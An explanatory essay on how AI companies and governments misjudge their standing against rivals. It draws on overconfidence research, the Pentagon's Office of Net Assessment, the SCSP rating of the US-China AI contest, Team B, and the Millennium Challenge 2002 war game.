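# Correcting inflated judgments of relative AI capability

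## What it means to misjudge one's own standing

In artificial intelligence, relative standing means how one's own AI capability compares with a rival's. Governments and AI companies form beliefs about it from published test scores, intelligence reports and the word of their own engineers. In an AI race, they use these beliefs to decide how fast to build and how much safety testing they have time for. The beliefs are often wrong, and often in the holder's favour. Defence ministries and businesses have tried to correct such errors by setting up offices that assess both sides together, telling teams to argue against their own plans, forecasting from the record of similar cases, tracking how accurate past judgments were, having outsiders do the measuring and trading information with rivals. To judge any of these remedies, one has to know what kind of error it is supposed to remove.

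Suppose the heads of two rival AI companies each put the chance that their own company leads at 70%. Only one company can lead, so the two chances cannot sum to more than 100%. These sum to 140%, so at least one is too high. If the two companies' combined evidence supported 60% for one and 40% for the other, one head's estimate would be 10 points too high and the other's 30. Nobody can yet say whose estimate is further off. Each head sees their own company from the inside but only what the other makes public, and each may have reasoned sensibly from that evidence.

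### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists long used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pulled them apart.

Overestimation is believing one's own performance is better than it is, regardless of how rivals perform. If a company's engineers think their model completes 60% of the tasks on a programming test, but it completes 45% in a careful run, they have overestimated it.

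Overplacement is believing one ranks higher against others than one does. The same company's leaders might think they are six months ahead of a competitor (that is, that the competitor will take six months to reach the score they have just reached) when the true gap is two. They are right that they lead, and they still overplace themselves. For this reason Moore and Healy subtract the true difference from the believed one:

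$$\text{overplacement} = (E[X_i] - E[X_j]) - (x_i - x_j)$$

Here $E[X_i]$ and $E[X_j]$ are the scores a person expects for herself and for the other, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the scores they actually get. For the company's lead, the calculation is six minus two, or four months of overplacement.

Overprecision is being more certain of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst may say she is 90% sure that the lead is between five and seven months. If only half the ranges she gives at 90% confidence contain the true value, she is overprecise, even if her guesses are too low as often as they are too high.

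By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement, although a separate literature on "better-than-average" beliefs adds to that last share. Much of the research cited on overconfidence therefore does not directly address how people judge their standing relative to others.

### Calibration and the Brier score

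Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who says "70%" many times is well calibrated if the event happens about seven in ten of those times.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the example of the two company heads, the one whose company turns out to lead scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the other scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Whichever company leads, their average is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored if both had said 50%.

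Over many predictions, the score depends on both calibration and how much the forecaster knows. Someone who says 70% ten times and is right seven times scores 0.21. Someone who says 90% ten times and is right nine times scores 0.09. Both are well calibrated, but the second has a lower score because they know more. If the first had been right only five times, they would have been overconfident and scored 0.29.

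Because the error is squared, a person also gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. If she believes the chance is $p$ and states $q$, her expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$ and rises if she overstates or understates the chance. Moore and Healy paid the participants in their experiment by a rule of the same family. With only two possible outcomes, the payment would be two dollars minus twice the Brier score.

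A single forecast is weak evidence of calibration. Someone who gave themselves a 70% chance of winning and then lost may have been unlucky. Poor calibration only becomes visible over many judgments with known answers, and the question of who leads in AI is seldom settled on a known date.

### Why a rival is hard to judge

Judging relative standing requires estimating a rival's performance as well as one's own, and the rival has reasons to hide information. An AI company's staff know about their own unreleased models and failed training runs, but they know about a rival's only from what it publishes and from rumour.

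People do not make up for this gap by thinking harder about their competitors. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What competition?*, compared founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm but held back, and volunteers in a laboratory market-entry game. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence, or lack of it, and gave relatively little attention to the strength of the competition, a habit called competitor neglect.

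The best-known experiment on the consequences of misjudging one's own standing is Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Danková and Servátka repeated it and describe the design in detail in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019). Each player starts a round with $10 and learns the capacity of a market, which is two, four, six or eight places. All players then choose simultaneously whether to enter. Those who stay out keep their $10. The entrants receive a rank, and those who fit within the capacity share $50, with more for the higher ranks (with four places, the payments are $20, $15, $10 and $5). The other entrants lose their $10. With four places, the group's gains and losses cancel out at nine entrants, and a tenth puts the group at a loss.

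Chance determined the ranks in 12 of the 24 rounds, and skill determined them in the other 12. Camerer and Lovallo measured skill with puzzles in two sessions and with a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. The same people played both kinds of round, so a taste for gambling alone would affect both equally. Players also earned $1 each time they correctly forecast how many others would enter, and they learned their ranks only at the end.

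More players entered when skill decided the ranks than when chance did. Entry was highest when the organisers had announced in the invitation that payoffs would depend on skill. The people who answered that invitation thought themselves good at quizzes, and they seem to have forgotten that the other players had come for the same reason. Players' forecasts of how many others would enter helped to rule out the simpler explanation that they had underestimated the number of entrants. They expected to make money themselves while the other entrants, on average, lost it. The leading AI companies are in a similar position, because each hired strong researchers to compete at the front and so did its rivals.

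Camerer and Lovallo's result is less solid than its fame suggests. Six of their eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka ran the game with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that ranking by skill increased entry. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often, whereas those in the original study had entered more often. In a second experiment, which used arithmetic instead of the quiz, they did not find the effect. So people who bet on their own skill against others sometimes enter in excessive numbers, depending on who they are and what the task is.

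Rivals also deliberately make their abilities harder to judge. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) describes a "confidence arms race" among politicians. Confident candidates win support, so each tries to sound surer than the next, until confidence no longer indicates ability. Companies that court investors and recruits face a similar temptation, and a rival who takes their announcements at face value will misjudge their abilities.

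### When the error runs the other way

People often rank themselves too low on hard tasks, so it would be wrong to conclude that everyone should simply think less of themselves. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. If two such students faced each other, their estimates would sum to only 12%. In negotiations with a deadline, buyer and seller each tend to think the time pressure hurts their own side and helps the other.

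Moore and Healy explain both errors with one piece of reasoning, and it requires no vanity. A person who has just finished a test and knows her own score must guess how others did. A good score may mean that the test was easy or that she is unusually able, and she does not know how much of each. Her best guess at the average score is

$$E[S \mid x] = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)x, \qquad \alpha = \frac{v_L}{v_S + v_L}$$

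where $x$ is her own score, $m$ is the average she expected beforehand, $v_S$ is how much tests vary in difficulty and $v_L$ is how much individuals vary in skill and luck. Suppose the two kinds of variation are equal, so that $\alpha$ is one half, and she expected an average of 5 out of 10. If she scores 9, she guesses that others scored 7 and believes she is two points ahead. If the test was simply easy and the others also scored 9, she has overplaced herself by two points. If she scores 1, she guesses 3 for the others and thinks she has fallen behind people who are level with her.

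Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes of varying difficulty. After each quiz, before seeing any answers, the students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Average score | Score they believed they had | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
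| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. Only overprecision, or being too sure of one's estimates, kept the same direction throughout. Students were about 90% confident in their ranges, but these contained the true score 73.1% of the time, and only 55.1% of the time when students made the estimate before seeing the quiz.

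A task is "hard" here if people do worse on it than they expected. Applied to AI, the theory implies that a company whose models beat its own forecasts will tend to think it has pulled ahead, even though the whole field may have had an equally good year. A company stuck on a failed training run will tend to assume its rivals are not having the same trouble. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, so it remains an inference from experiments with quizzes.

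Misplacement of this kind also leads to bad choices. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz and let each person choose which one to compete on for a prize. Of these, 107 chose the easy quiz, where the average entrant's expected winnings were $2.52, compared with $5.09 on the hard one. Participants expected the easy contest to draw more people but slightly underestimated how many. Cain and colleagues attributed the crowding to overplacement, but the misplacement they measured was slight, at 0.30 points too high on the easy quiz and 0.12 too low on the hard one.

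Experience alone did not steadily reduce the errors of the students in Moore and Healy's experiment. They saw their own score and the other person's after each of the 18 rounds, but their errors persisted because they faced the same problem again with each new quiz. Information about the particular opponent does help, since Moore and Small (2007) found that misplacement weakens when people learn accurately how others performed.

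A field study by Isabelle Engeler and Gerald Häubl complicates that remedy. Before a mountain race, they asked 966 runners to predict their own finishing time and the average one. According to Research2Reality, 48% expected to beat the average, and 81% of them were right, while 52% expected to fall short of it, and 73% of them were right. About 9% of the field was therefore wrongly optimistic and 14% wrongly pessimistic. The wrongly optimistic runners had mostly misjudged their own times, while the wrongly pessimistic ones had predicted their own times well but thought too highly of everyone else. According to the University of Alberta's *Predicting One's Performance*, Engeler and Häubl found the same asymmetry when they went back to Moore and Small's data. If this holds for organisations, better intelligence on the rival would mainly help those who wrongly think they are behind, while those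 who wrongly think they are ahead would need to measure their own systems more accurately.

### Three tests for a remedy

A practice that only lowers confidence will help those who overestimate their standing and harm those who underestimate it. Any remedy should therefore be judged by whether it changes the belief, whether it brings the belief closer to the truth, and whether it changes the decision.

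Suppose a company's leaders believe they are six months ahead when their true lead is four months. They will delay a release for extra safety testing only if they think their lead exceeds three months. If a red team, a group assigned to argue against the organisation's own estimate, persuades them that the lead is four months, their estimate becomes correct and they still delay the release, as they would have before. If the red team instead persuades them that the lead is two months, their estimate is as far below the truth as it originally was above it, and they rush out a release that they had time to test.

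The truth test is the hardest of the three to run. It requires a correct answer to compare the belief with, and how far one AI company is ahead of another may become known only months later, or never.

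## Net assessment offices

An organisation can guard against competitor neglect by making someone responsible for studying both sides at once. Defence planners call such a comparison of two sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends a net assessment.

Governments seldom produce a net assessment by default. In the United States, intelligence agencies study foreign forces and generally do not study American ones. The armed services know their own forces well, but they compete for money, which gives them reasons to slant their reports. A defence secretary who wants to know which side is ahead therefore gets two partial accounts from people who have not worked together.

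In 1973, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger agreed to set up the Office of Net Assessment in the Pentagon. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, had spent two decades at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the American military. He ran the office until January 2015. According to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), the director had to assess the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities in comparison with those of other countries, and so identify threats and opportunities.

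### Marshall's method

Marshall left no manual, and most of his office's assessments remain secret, but the outline of the work is well known. It began with choosing a competition to study. The question of whether America or the Soviet Union was stronger was too broad to answer, so the early assessments covered narrower competitions, such as the nuclear balance, the balance in Central Europe and the balance at sea.

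The staff then compared the two sides' forces and how those forces were changing. If one side has 10,000 tanks and adds 100 a year, while the other has 8,000 and adds 500, the first side's lead of 2,000 tanks will be gone in five years. Counts alone were also of limited use. In a 1966 RAND paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall had argued that the same forces may be strong in one war and weak in another, depending on the opponent, the place and the amount of warning.

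The next step was to identify asymmetries, the ways in which the two sides differed in kind. The Soviet Union spent heavily on defending its long borders against bombers. Marshall argued that the United States should keep its bombers partly because they made Moscow keep paying for those defences, which left it less money for weapons that threatened the West.

The staff also asked how the rival saw the balance, since a rival acts on its own estimate. In the early 1980s, Soviet generals wrote that accurate long-range conventional weapons were becoming nearly as effective as nuclear ones, and worried about the American lead in the necessary electronics. Marshall's office took those writings seriously before many American officers saw their own technology that way.

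Finally, Marshall's office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders. Andrew Krepinevich, who once served on Marshall's staff, explains why in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay reproduced by the Center for a New American Security. If the findings had gone through the department's bureaucracy first, the parts of it with a stake in them could have blocked or weakened them. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of the conventional wisdom.

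The comparison is meant to correct inflated beliefs by forcing the assessor to examine the rival in the same detail as his own side. Reporting directly to the decision-maker prevents intermediaries from changing the corrected estimate. Neither step guards against the assessor's own mistakes, and a staff chosen for its scepticism may also contradict the conventional wisdom when it is right.

### How heavy was the Soviet military burden?

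Nobody has run a controlled test of net assessment, so the evidence consists of cases. The best-known dispute of Marshall's career concerned the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military:

$$\text{military burden} = \frac{\text{military spending}}{\text{national output}}$$

Burden is spending divided by output, so an analyst can misjudge it by getting either number wrong. If spending is 15 and output is estimated at 100, the burden appears to be 15%, but if output is really only 75, it is 20%.

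The CIA long estimated that defense spending took up 6 to 8% of Soviet output. In 1976 it raised the estimate to between 11 and 13% because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought, not because it had found more weapons. The higher figure meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had believed, but some people in Washington took it as a sign of a stronger enemy.

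Marshall thought the new estimate was still too low. He argued that the CIA overstated the size of the Soviet economy, which it put at more than half that of the American one. He also wanted the burden to include costs the agency left out, such as subsidies to Soviet allies and the upkeep of factories that could switch to arms production in wartime.

The later evidence favours Marshall. The CIA's own figure rose to roughly 15 to 17% in the 1980s, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that military production took 20% of output. No figure is definitive, because Soviet planners set prices that did not reflect real costs. The CIA's defenders can also point out that it counted the weapons themselves fairly well.

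Marshall was correcting American pessimism here. Officials who believed that the Soviet Union could easily afford its forces were underestimating America's standing in a long competition. The correction also influenced policy to some extent. In 1986 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger adopted "competitive strategies", an approach from Marshall's circle that steered American spending towards weapons expensive for Moscow to counter. But American military spending had started to rise years earlier for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much difference the argument about the Soviet military burden made.

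### The argument over Central Europe

Later evidence could at least narrow estimates of the Soviet burden, but scholars who argued over whether the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could quickly defeat NATO in a conventional war never got an answer.

John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Warsaw Pact could not quickly defeat NATO in Central Europe. He relied partly on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, and the Pact's overall advantage was well below that. Barry Posen reached a similar conclusion in 1984 with a model of losses and of how far a front would stretch after a breakthrough. He also thought that the usual force counts undervalued NATO because it spent a larger share of its money on supply, repair and air support, which tank counts leave out.

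An overall force ratio is not enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. Suppose an attacker has 15 units and a defender has 10, spread evenly over ten sectors of the front. The attacker can place one unit in each of eight sectors and the remaining seven in the other two. It then outnumbers the defender by 3.5 to one in those two sectors, compared with 1.5 to one overall. The outcome depends on whether the defender notices and moves its reserves in time, and on whether the ground has room for so many attackers. Mearsheimer thought that the terrain and NATO's reserves would prevent a quick breakthrough as long as NATO mobilised promptly.

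Eliot Cohen attacked this reasoning in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988), arguing that the optimists relied on simple models and on assumptions that favoured NATO. He thought they gave too little weight to surprise, to how Soviet officers planned to fight and to the chance that a dozen or more allied governments would hesitate before mobilising. Mearsheimer and Posen replied the following year that Cohen had listed reasons for pessimism without producing a better estimate.

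The Warsaw Pact collapsed before anyone could test either view. Documents that emerged later partly supported each side. East German and Polish papers described plans for a rapid offensive to the Rhine, as Cohen might have expected, but the plans also involved the early use of nuclear weapons, which neither side's conventional calculation covered. The Pact's rapid collapse makes it doubtful that its Polish and Hungarian troops would have fought reliably. The 1990 treaty that limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe owed far more to Gorbachev's willingness to give up the Soviet advantage than to the debate.

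The quarrel shows a weakness in net assessment as a remedy. Both camps compared the two sides using much the same information about divisions and weapons, but they disagreed about warning, morale and political will, for which nobody had good data. A comparison cannot be more accurate than the judgments that go into it. An AI assessor who knows how many chips each country has but must guess how well each company's researchers use them has the same problem.

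### Assessments before the Second World War

The years before 1939 provide cases with known outcomes. *Calculations* (1992), edited by Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, collects studies of seven powers in that period. None had an office like Marshall's, but all had to judge their standing against likely enemies.

Britain had some of the best institutions for net assessment. Its Committee of Imperial Defence brought ministers and the heads of the armed services together, and its staff wrote joint appraisals of a possible war with Germany. Even so, British planners badly overestimated the Luftwaffe, the German air force. In 1937 they expected that German bombing could kill 600,000 people in sixty days. German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war.

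The planners had extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War, and they assumed that Germany would use all its bombers against British cities. But in September 1938, when Britain and Germany were close to war over Czechoslovakia, General Hellmuth Felmy, whose air fleet would have carried out the attack, reported that he lacked the means for a decisive air war against Britain. His bombers had to fly from bases in Germany, which were too far away for effective raids.

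In March 1938 the British chiefs of staff advised that Britain and its possible allies could do nothing to stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. They knew the gaps in Britain's own defences well, but gave much less weight to Germany's shortages of raw materials and trained reserves, or to its unfinished fortifications in the west. Like the wrongly pessimistic mountain runners, they got their relative standing wrong because they misjudged their rival.

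How much this affected policy is disputed. Fear of bombing strengthened the case for the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, but Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war. It is even harder to judge whether Britain should have fought in 1938, because it used the extra year to build modern fighters and extend its radar chain. By early 1939, the chiefs' appraisals had become more hopeful, and in March Britain promised to defend Poland. The German occupation of Prague that month probably did more to change the policy than any appraisal.

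In Germany the error was overconfidence. In a series of memoranda in the summer of 1938, General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's general staff, warned that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring in Britain and France and lead to a long war that Germany could not win. Hitler was unmoved, and Beck resigned in August. A few weeks later, Britain and France gave way at Munich. Beck had been wrong about how they would respond, and this left Germany's leaders with no reason to listen to him, although Germany did lose a long war seven years later.

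Japan came closest to conducting a proper net assessment. In the summer of 1941, the government's Total War Research Institute had young officials and officers act as a cabinet and simulate a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would lose and presented the result to the leading members of the real cabinet in August. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that wars do not always go as planned, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

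Of the three tests for a remedy, the Japanese exercise passed the one on truth but failed the one on decisions. Its findings went directly to the top, which Marshall considered essential. Direct access guarantees a hearing, but leaders can still ignore the findings. These cases make assessment in general look worse than it is, because historians chose the period for the war that followed, and an estimate that prevents a war leaves them much less to study.

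### The closure of the Office of Net Assessment

Defenders of Marshall's office often point to its work on China. Krepinevich recalls that few people in Washington saw China as a future threat in the 1990s, while the office's analysts concluded that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn the American-led order. He calls their findings prescient. If he is right, the office corrected an inflated belief in America's lasting superiority at least a decade before most of the government did. He says it did this with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

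China's rise is strong evidence that the analysts got one large question right, but weaker evidence that their method works. Krepinevich worked for the office, and he chose the example after the outcome was known. An office that regularly warned of distant threats would also have been right about some of them, even with a poor method. Judging the office fairly would require a list of all its forecasts, including those that failed, but secrecy prevents this. Many of its forecasts also looked 20 to 30 years ahead, so it has only recently become possible to check them.

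In a letter of 7 February 2025 to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, accused the Office of Net Assessment of "financial waste" and of "not performing its mission for the taxpayer", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. He asked for details of the net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and of its contracts over the previous decade. The Independent reported his claim that closing the office would save more than $20 million a year. That is about 0.002% of the Pentagon's budget of around $850 billion.

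The saving is therefore tiny, but the question about output is serious. An office can pay outside researchers for interesting studies without comparing the two sides, and only the comparison is supposed to correct a false belief about relative standing. The office had also changed direction. When Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded Marshall in 2015, the defence secretary wanted it to give more attention to near-term threats alongside its long-range studies.

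On 13 March 2025, Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the office. His memo reassigned its staff, ended its contracts and gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding it in line with the secretary's priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025), presented this as a matter of focus and efficiency. Others saw a political motive. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (RSIS, 2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, points to a Pentagon social media post, published the day after the order, that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", a phrase that President Trump's supporters use for the investigation of his 2016 campaign. The commentary also argues that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the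 risk of miscalculation.

The office seems to have come back in some form. In October 2025, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored it but downgraded it, with less money than before. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a vendor's summary of federal budget documents, puts one net assessment research line in the 2026 budget request at $3.5 million, though that may not be the office's whole budget. In August 2026, however, the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office still listed both the office and the director's position as disestablished and recorded no restoration. Both accounts can be true, because the Historical Office does not present its list as comprehensive, and a small office could exist without a director who advises the secretary personally. But Marshall's design gave the office direct access to the secretary, which kept other departments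 from softening its findings, so an office without that access would be a weaker remedy.

### Rating the AI contest between the United States and China

While the Pentagon was closing its own office, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was publishing comparisons of American and Chinese strength in various technologies. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rates AI as "contested", with moderate confidence, and gives the same rating and confidence to the direction in which the contest is moving.

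The evidence behind the rating is mixed. On the American side, SCSP notes that a handful of large companies had produced most of the world's foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) in the previous five years. Private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times as high in the United States as in China, and 897 new American AI companies started that year. SCSP credits China with the most language model developers in the world and a growing share of research by universities and companies such as Alibaba. It also cites a report that DeepSeek's V3 model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

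SCSP then names two uncertainties. Chinese companies may use open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to get round American hardware restrictions, and American companies may not find enough electricity for their data centres. These are asymmetries in Marshall's sense because the two countries face different obstacles, not just different amounts of the same one.

SCSP gives no rule for reaching its verdict from the evidence. It does not state how to weigh a ninefold lead in investment against a strong Chinese model, or what result would have changed "contested" to a lead for one side. Another analyst could accept every fact on the list and conclude that the United States was ahead. Much of the evidence also concerns inputs to AI, such as money, companies and patents, which are weaker evidence of how capable the resulting systems are.

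SCSP also gives its confidence as a word, "moderate", although it labels this a "confidence interval", which is a range of numbers. Nobody can score "contested, moderate" for accuracy. If SCSP had instead put a 70% chance on the best Chinese model trailing the best American one by less than six months on a named test at the end of 2025, someone could have checked the forecast and given it a Brier score. The label also covers a lead of one month and perhaps one of five, which could call for opposite decisions about delaying a release.

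Even so, the rating may be useful to leaders who assume the United States is comfortably ahead. It gives them a reason to look at China's strengths, which is the first task of a net assessment. An assessor applying Marshall's method more fully would start with a narrower contest, such as the ability to find flaws in software, and compare both countries' best systems on the same date. The assessor would also ask whether Chinese officials believe they are behind, because a government that thinks it is losing may take more risks than one that thinks it is level.

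Assessing AI is harder than counting tanks for two reasons. The Pentagon owns American tanks, but private companies own the leading American models, so a government assessor may be poorly informed about his own side. SCSP observes that the big American technology companies were already becoming more secretive about their research. AI also changes faster than armies, on which Marshall's staff could spend years for a single assessment. Much of SCSP's evidence came from 2023 and 2024, and several generations of models have appeared since. A net assessment of AI would need continual revision so that it doesn't correct old errors with outdated facts.

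### Who has this job in government?

No American government body is known to produce for AI what Marshall's office was supposed to produce for military power, but several do part of the task. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is mainly meant to prepare the department for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most kinds of intellectual work). It must also study what adversaries are doing in this area, so very senior officials will consider both sides together. However, the committee also has to plan the department's own adoption of AI, and people responsible for a programme are not the most detached judges of how it compares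 with a rival's. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests individual models. It also has a mandate to assess American and foreign AI systems and the state of the competition between them.

The Pentagon's main AI office has a different purpose. In autumn 2026, the department renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, following an order from President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes it as the office that leads the department's use of AI, including the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform. She mentions no duty to compare American AI with China's. She reports that the office's new website names only two of its officials,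 and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. Outside analysts now have less information for assessing the American side of the balance.

In October 2026 Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, a post that Defense One described as White House AI czar. Clayton already oversees the agencies that study China's AI, and as czar he will deal with the American companies and agencies that build and use AI. He is therefore better placed than most officials to see information on both countries, but it is not yet clear whether anyone on his staff has the job of comparing the two. Holding both posts also carries a risk that Marshall's office was designed to avoid, because an official responsible for the success of American AI policy would be judging his own work whenever he told the president how far ahead the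 country was.

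## Red teams and assigned dissent

An official who would otherwise be judging his own work can have a red team argue against it. AI companies also use the term for teams that try to make a model behave harmfully, for example by coaxing it into explaining how to build a weapon. A company learns from this how safe its model is, but very little about whether it is ahead of its rivals. To learn that, it would need a red team to argue against a belief such as "we are six months ahead".

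### Three forms of red team

A devil's advocate is a member of a group who must argue against the plan that the group favours. She uses the information the group already has to raise objections for the others to answer. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, she also proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Only one person has to dissent, whereas in a pre-mortem the whole team imagines that its plan has failed. The method takes little effort, but the advocate usually knows no more about the competitor than her colleagues do, so she can expose weak arguments but not supply missing facts.

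A rival team receives the same evidence as the original team and writes its own estimate. Suppose a company's unreleased model reached a test score in January, and a competitor published a model with the same score in July. One team might assume that the competitor publishes its models as soon as they are ready and put the company's lead at six months, while the other assumes that the competitor spent four months testing the model before publication and puts the lead at two. Comparing the estimates shows that the estimated lead depends on a guess about the competitor's release habits, which the company can then investigate.

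In a war game, people choose the opponent's moves, and umpires or a computer work out the results. The organisers supply the forces, the rules and a commander who is supposed to do whatever a real enemy might. The game produces a sequence of moves and losses, which may include an attack that nobody on the organisers' side had thought of. The result can be more persuasive than an argument, but it depends on the rules and on who can change them.

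### Team B

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, wrote to President Gerald Ford about the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments of the American intelligence agencies. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the board thought the estimates had been understating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. It wanted outside experts to write a competing estimate from the same secret data.

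CIA director William Colby rejected the idea. The Los Angeles Times (1993) links its revival to the 1976 election, in which Ford faced a strong challenge from his party's right. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the exercise that May against the advice of his top analysts.

Team B consisted of sixteen experts, and Team A of the agencies' own analysts. Team B's panels studied Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, attracted most of the later attention. It argued that the agencies counted weapons carefully but consistently underestimated the Soviet threat because they assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel believed that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win such a war, not just to deter one. It also blamed rivalry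 between agencies and the habit of studying each Soviet weapon in isolation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the panel's report and argues that some of these faults still damage American assessments.

Some of the panel's judgments could be checked. It expected Soviet factories to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had about 235 that year. The panel also made judgments that were almost impossible to refute. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the navy might have put one into service anyway.

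Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had once worked on such estimates, concluded in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had already overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, so Team B's corrections were in the wrong direction.

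Team B's criticism of the agencies' methods has held up better. Reviewers in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* complained that Team B had not documented its case, and called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". But they agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought, a gap that Marshall's office was also trying to fill. A critic can correctly identify a poor method and still misjudge whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low.

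The choice of critics probably contributed to the mistake. The Senate committee objected that Pipes's panel represented only part of the range of expert opinion, though it did not try to decide which team was right. The advisory board had asked for the exercise because it already believed that the estimates were too low, and the people chosen for the panel agreed. A government that suspects its analysts of underrating Chinese AI could easily choose its critics the same way. It would learn more from two rival teams, one arguing that the estimate is too low and the other that it is too high, if both had to make checkable forecasts.

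The effect on policy is harder to establish. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers whether the outsiders contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981, so the panel's ideas had at least one advocate in the White House. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have strengthened the case for higher spending even if Team B had never met.

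### Millennium Challenge 2002

Team B's organisers chose critics who shared their suspicions, but the organisers of Millennium Challenge, a US war game held in the summer of 2002, chose an independent critic and then restricted what he could do. The US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for all the armed services, ran the game. Spoils of War's *The US Military Rigged a War Game* puts the game's budget at $250 million and the number of participants at 13,500. An American "Blue" force with new technology and methods faced a "Red" enemy that resembled Iran. The critic, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general named Paul Van Riper, commanded Red.

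Van Riper expected Blue to intercept his radio messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. After Blue demanded his surrender, he attacked first, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The computer counted 16 Blue warships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers then refloated the fleet and started again. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reasonably argued that a force killed on the first day would have had nothing to do for the remaining 13 days. Defenders of the exercise also argued that quirks of the simulation had made the ships easier to hit than real ones would be.

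The new rules are harder to defend. Van Riper said officials forbade him to use certain weapons or shoot down approaching aircraft, and ordered him to reveal where some of his units were. Blue won. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained Red's free play to secure that result, and described the final outcome as "scripted".

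Joint Forces Command developed the ideas the game was testing, wrote the rules, ran the simulation and reported the results. Whenever Red found a weakness, the command could rule out the move that had exposed it. Blue's eventual victory therefore wasn't evidence that its methods worked, since the rules would have produced a victory either way. Red's early success was more informative because the command had not arranged it, although a single run of an imperfect simulation can't establish how a real war would go.

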